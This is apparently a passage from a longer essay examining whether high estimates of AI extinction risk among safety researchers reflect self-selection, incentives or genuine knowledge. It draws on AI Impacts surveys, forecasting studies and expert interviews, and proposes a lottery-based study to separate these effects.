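Suppose 1,000 people hear the argument that AI could destroy humanity. Afterwards 900 of them put the risk at 2% and 100 put it at 30%, so the average is

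(900 × 2% + 100 × 30%) ÷ 1,000 = 4.8%.

A new field then hires 80 of the worried people and 20 of the calm ones. Its average is

(80 × 30% + 20 × 2%) ÷ 100 = 24.4%,

about five times as high, and its median is 30% instead of 2%.

A worried person in this example is 36 times as likely to join as a calm one, which is extreme. But if she were only five times as likely, the average in the field would still be about 12%. If 10% of the worried staff and 30% of the calm staff then resigned each year, and nobody replaced them, the average would reach about 15% after two years.

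The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner described a similar process in a 2017 model of industry funding. In their model, companies fund scientists whose methods already tend to produce results that suit the companies, without corrupting anyone. Those scientists get more done and gain influence, and the whole community drifts towards the companies' preferred conclusion. A funder who is sincerely worried about AI could have the same effect by choosing applicants who she thinks understand the problem.

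Arguments go through a similar filter. People who think AI may well kill everyone have an urgent reason to write essays, organise meetings and prepare answers to objections. Doubters, like the early readers who went back to their other work, seldom do, and those who do are often angry. So a student who looks up both sides may find careful work on one and insults on the other, whichever side is right. If better presentation left 150 of the next 1,000 listeners worried instead of 100, their average estimate would rise from 4.8% to 6.2%, and funders would have more worried people to hire. This could change if governments pass rules that cost AI companies a lot of money, because the companies would then have a reason to pay for well-prepared arguments for doubt.

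### AI researchers in general

One way to check for selection is to survey AI researchers who don't work on the danger. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has done this four times by writing to people who have published at leading AI conferences and journals. Alexander cites the latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which was conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

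According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the average was 18.3%. A year earlier the median had been 5%. Across the three versions of the question that AI Impacts used, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% at least 25%.

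Few of these people would lose their jobs if AI turned out to be safe, but they aren't a neutral sample. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys like this may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. That seems plausible, since someone who thought the technology was deadly might have chosen another career. Portfolio also reports that employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies publish less than they used to.

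The low response rate matters more. Nine in ten people didn't answer, and the worried may have been keener to. If people who give at least 10% were k times as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be

0.51 ÷ (0.51 + 0.49k).

AI researchers who gave at least 10% would make up 34% of the field if they were twice as likely as others to reply, and 26% even if they were three times as likely.

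AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, which mostly concerns the 2023 round, gives reasons to think the bias was smaller than that. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts paid people to take part, and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few left in protest at the questions about extinction. Only 10.3% said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about the subject little or very little gave a median estimate of 5%, the same as the whole sample.

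This last result is evidence that incentives aren't needed to explain a typical estimate of about 5%. Someone who can hardly remember thinking about the subject hasn't built a career on it, and her friends probably don't judge her by her answer. But her answer also has little value as expert opinion. People who aren't used to giving probabilities may write 5% when they mean "very unlikely", and would have written 0.01% if they had thought harder. The FAQ lists this among the common criticisms.

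Critics have also suggested that AI Impacts might want results that please its funders. AI Impacts replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to try to please anyone. That answer is incomplete, because the work may be easy to fund because funders expect to like the results. The vague invitation is a better defence, and so is the open-source code from a reanalysis of the 2023 data, which lets sceptics check the calculations.

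The earlier rounds suggest the worry among ordinary AI researchers is fairly old. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. Yet *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that half of the respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was unlikely to be broadly correct. Many of them must have had in mind a danger other than the one I. J. Good described. The median was still 5% in 2022, though AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) mentions another survey in which a similar question produced a figure of 2%.

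Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines about the 2023 round, which all reported some version of researchers thinking there was a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The researchers' answers varied so much that the average was about 16%, three times the median, so the headlines wrongly suggest that they agreed on a figure. Many were also unsure what to expect. Grace and her colleagues found that among people who expected more good than harm from human-level AI, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Among those who expected more harm than good, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good one.

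### Safety researchers and forecasters

People who work on AI risk give higher figures. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended, and the median answer was 30%. He also asked how likely the same loss was as a result of too little technical safety research, and the median was 20%.

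*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a 2026 survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests. The institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period. The median expert gave this a 2% chance of happening by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and a 10% chance if progress is rapid.

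The institute had found a wide gap between experts and superforecasters in a 2022 tournament, where both groups spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. In a study published in 2024, the institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, spend eight weeks working out why they disagreed. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe before 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

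Eight weeks of argument with well-informed opponents therefore made little difference to either side. If the two groups had disagreed only because they had read different things, the gap should have narrowed more. It is unclear what else kept them apart. The sceptics may have found the arguments weak, or may have learned from years of forecasting contests that dramatic change seldom comes as quickly as people predict.

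| Survey | Who answered | What they estimated | Response rate | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 AI researchers | Extremely bad long-run effect of human-level AI | 21% | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 AI researchers | The same | 17% | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 15% | 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | The same | 10% | 10% |
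| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 people working on AI risk | Much worse future because AI didn't do what its users intended | 38% | 30% |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | AI experts; superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | Volunteers | 3%; 0.38% |
| Study of disagreement, 2024 | 11 worried people; 11 sceptics | Existential catastrophe before 2100 | Chosen for their views | 20%; 0.12% |
| Forecasting panel, 2026 | AI experts | Over 10% of people dead within five years, by 2100 | Standing panel | 2% if progress is slow; 10% if rapid |

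The medians in the table range from 0.12% to 30%, but they answer different questions. Someone who thinks humans will probably lose control of their future but survive could give a high answer to Bensinger and a low one in the tournament. The 5% from the 2008 Oxford conference was higher than the AI experts' 3% in the tournament, although neither group was a random sample.

### How much the question matters

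The same people can also give very different answers when the threshold for a disaster changes. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters gave 70%, so they aren't calmer than experts about every AI risk.

Similarly, NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a study in which more than 270 experts gave a 10% chance that, without further safeguards, AI would cause catastrophic harm within five years, meaning more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A newspaper could easily print this 10% next to the 10% that AI researchers gave for extinction or disempowerment, though the events are very different.

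People don't always answer closely related questions consistently. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly assigned people to different versions of its question about extinction or disempowerment. The median estimate was 5% among those asked about the chance from any AI advance and 10% among those asked only about the chance from humans losing control of AI, although losing control is just one of the ways it could happen. Because a few words can double a median, a twofold difference between two surveys with different wording is only weak evidence of a difference between the people who answered.

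Expectations about the speed of progress make a difference too. Suppose two people both accept the panel's figures of 2% for a slow world and 10% for a rapid one, and for simplicity think that no other outcome is possible. One of them gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other gives it a 90% chance. Their overall estimates are

(0.9 × 2%) + (0.1 × 10%) = 2.8%

(0.1 × 2%) + (0.9 × 10%) = 9.2%.

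The second estimate is more than three times the first, though the two people agree about how dangerous each world would be. A survey that asked only for the final number would make one of them look much more alarmed about AI than the other.

### People who chose to be asked

An audience's average estimate of AI risk can be high without anybody being paid. Before an event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience for the chance of extinction or disempowerment. The average was 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), against 16.2% for AI researchers on a similar question in 2023. The paper attributes the gap partly to self-selection, since people who already worried were more likely to come. The Harvard question also differed slightly, because it concerned AI development that went on "unimpeded", and AI had advanced a lot since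 the 2023 survey.

Interviews with insiders involve even more selection. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, filmed 22 current and former employees of the leading AI companies. It had released 12 of the interviews when the Czech technology site SMARTmania described them in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented.

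Nanda told Palisade that he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. If others in his position think the same way, selection alone could leave AI companies with safety staff who consider the danger real but reducible, a view that also suits their jobs. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

*Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer looked for a range of opinions and backgrounds, but everyone he approached already accepted to some extent that AI could be an existential risk, and nobody from MIRI was available. Even so, the experts disagreed more than he expected. Seven accepted to some degree the usual story, in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Selecting people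 who believe the danger is real therefore needn't produce agreement about why it is real.

### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the best-known examples of people who became alarmed without an obvious incentive to. Both had spent decades developing the methods behind today's AI, and both began warning the public in 2023, when Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely. Neither depended on grants for AI safety, and their reputations rested on the technology they were calling dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Bengio as saying in 2023 that there was a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic".

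Neither man needed the money, yet both gave such estimates. As with Karnofsky, the wish to stay consistent should also have held them back. But both received a great deal of attention, and Bengio later acquired a stake in the danger being real when he founded LawZero, a nonprofit for safer AI. His 2023 figure is useful because it predates LawZero.

Journalists also tend to seek out worried experts, so Hinton's and Bengio's alarm doesn't show what eminent scientists think on average. A list drawn up for an unrelated reason is a better starting point. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, for work on neural networks, with Yann LeCun, who has consistently dismissed the danger. Two worried winners out of three is a high proportion, but three is a tiny sample, and LeCun worked for Meta, a company that develops AI, for most of the years in which he dismissed it.

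The AI Impacts surveys are better evidence for this purpose because they cover many people who have no fame to gain. Hinton and Bengio provide a different kind of evidence, since each understood the technology in depth, was less worried for years, and then publicly changed his mind.

### Three histories, one result

The example with 1,000 people explained a gap between 4.8% and 24.4% by selection alone, but two other histories would produce the same figures.

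Suppose the field hires 100 people at random, so that they start with the same average estimate as everyone else, 4.8%. They spend years studying AI systems, see results that few outsiders know about, and conclude that the evidence supports 24.4%. Any careful outsider who saw the same results would reach the same figure. In this case the gap comes from knowledge, and outsiders should move towards the field's estimate.

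In the alternative case, the field hires the same 100 people and the inflation claim is true of them. Their average still reaches 24.4% after a few years, but nothing they have seen justifies the increase, so outsiders should ignore it.

A survey taken at the end can't tell these histories apart, however large it is and even if it asks people for their reasons. All three processes could be operating at once.

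The same problem arises inside the AI industry. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than employees of the leading companies that it would cause explosive growth. The employees may know more, because they use systems that academics haven't seen. People who expect explosive growth may also be more likely to join those companies. Or employees may think explosive growth more likely because their shares would be worth a great deal if it happened.

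Critics who cite the superforecasters as a neutral standard face the same difficulty. Superforecasters may give low estimates because they reason better, or because they know less about AI. Contests whose questions resolve within a few years may also favor people who rarely expect anything unprecedented, a habit that helps with most questions but might mislead them about AI catastrophe.

Data by year of entry would help a little, but none of the surveys in the table sorts people by when they took up AI risk. Suppose one did, and people who started in 2016 gave an average estimate of 35%, while those who started in 2024 averaged 20%. The gap could exist because estimates rise with years in the field, because doubters from 2016 have left, or because people had to be more worried to join in 2016, when the subject was less respectable.

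Estimates from the same people before and after they joined would be much more useful, but none of these surveys has them. Such estimates would split the gap into two parts. If people who joined had averaged 15% beforehand, and the general average was 4.8%, selection would account for 10.2 of the 19.6 points in the example, and something that happened after they joined for the other 9.4. Those 9.4 points could still be either knowledge or inflation.

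### A study that could separate them

To separate the effects of knowledge and incentives, researchers would have to give some people the knowledge without the incentives. They could work with a fellowship that places people at AI risk nonprofits and has many more qualified applicants than positions. Before learning whether they got in, all applicants would privately write down their estimate of the risk and their reasons for it. A lottery would then assign the qualified applicants to three groups. The first would work at a nonprofit. The second would get the same salary to study the same material at a university, with a written promise that their conclusions wouldn't affect their pay or references. The third would get neither offer.

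The researchers would also survey similar people who had never applied. After two years, the results might look like this. The figures are invented.

| Group | Average at the start | Average after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Similar people who never applied | 5% | 6% |
| Applicants who got no place | 15% | 16% |
| Applicants who studied independently | 15% | 20% |
| Applicants who joined a nonprofit | 15% | 26% |

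The nonprofit staff now give an estimate of 26%, 20 points higher than the 6% given by people who never applied. Selection accounts for 10 of these points, because applicants who got no place give 16%. Studying the subject accounts for another 4 (from 16% to 20%), and working at a nonprofit accounts for the last 6.

If the nonprofit staff and the independent group had ended up with the same average, that would be good evidence that the workplace hadn't inflated the staff's estimates. If none of the applicants' averages had moved, the gap would be due to selection, as in the example with 80 worried hires. And if the nonprofit staff had ended up below the independent group, the workplace would be making them calmer, perhaps because people like to think their own work is solving the problem.

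The 6 points could still reflect knowledge if the nonprofit staff had seen results that the others hadn't, so the researchers would need to show unpublished results to the independent group as well. The 4 points from study also need checking, because a reading list drawn up by worried people could raise estimates even among readers with no incentive. Sceptics should choose half of the list. The researchers could also have everyone predict what AI systems will be able to do a year later. If the nonprofit staff made better predictions than the independent group, that would be some evidence that they had learned more, though predicting next year's systems well doesn't make someone right about extinction.

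A second lottery could test whether the job keeps people's estimates from falling. It would give half of the nonprofit staff two-year contracts and the other half four-year contracts. If the two-year group's estimates had drifted down towards the independent group's by the fourth year, while the four-year group's had stayed at 26%, the job had probably been sustaining part of the estimate. People leaving because they doubted the danger couldn't explain the difference, since the lottery would have decided who left.

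The study would have to be large. If individual estimates typically differ from the average by about 20 points, then to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference between two groups, each group needs roughly

16 × (20 ÷ 6)² ≈ 178 people.

The study would need more than 500 people across three groups of applicants, which is a lot for a small field. Comparing each person with their own starting estimate would reduce the number, and so would running the study at several fellowships. But some applicants would refuse to have their careers decided by lottery, and people who dropped out might differ from those who stayed.

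A cheaper study would need no lottery. Funders, nonprofits and AI companies could ask all applicants to give a dated estimate to an outside body, which would keep the estimates from employers and survey the same people every year, including those who were turned down or later left. This would measure selection well and show how far estimates move after people join, but it couldn't show whether they moved because of what people learned on the job or because of incentives. It would also be too late for people who joined in 2018, unless they wrote down an estimate at the time.
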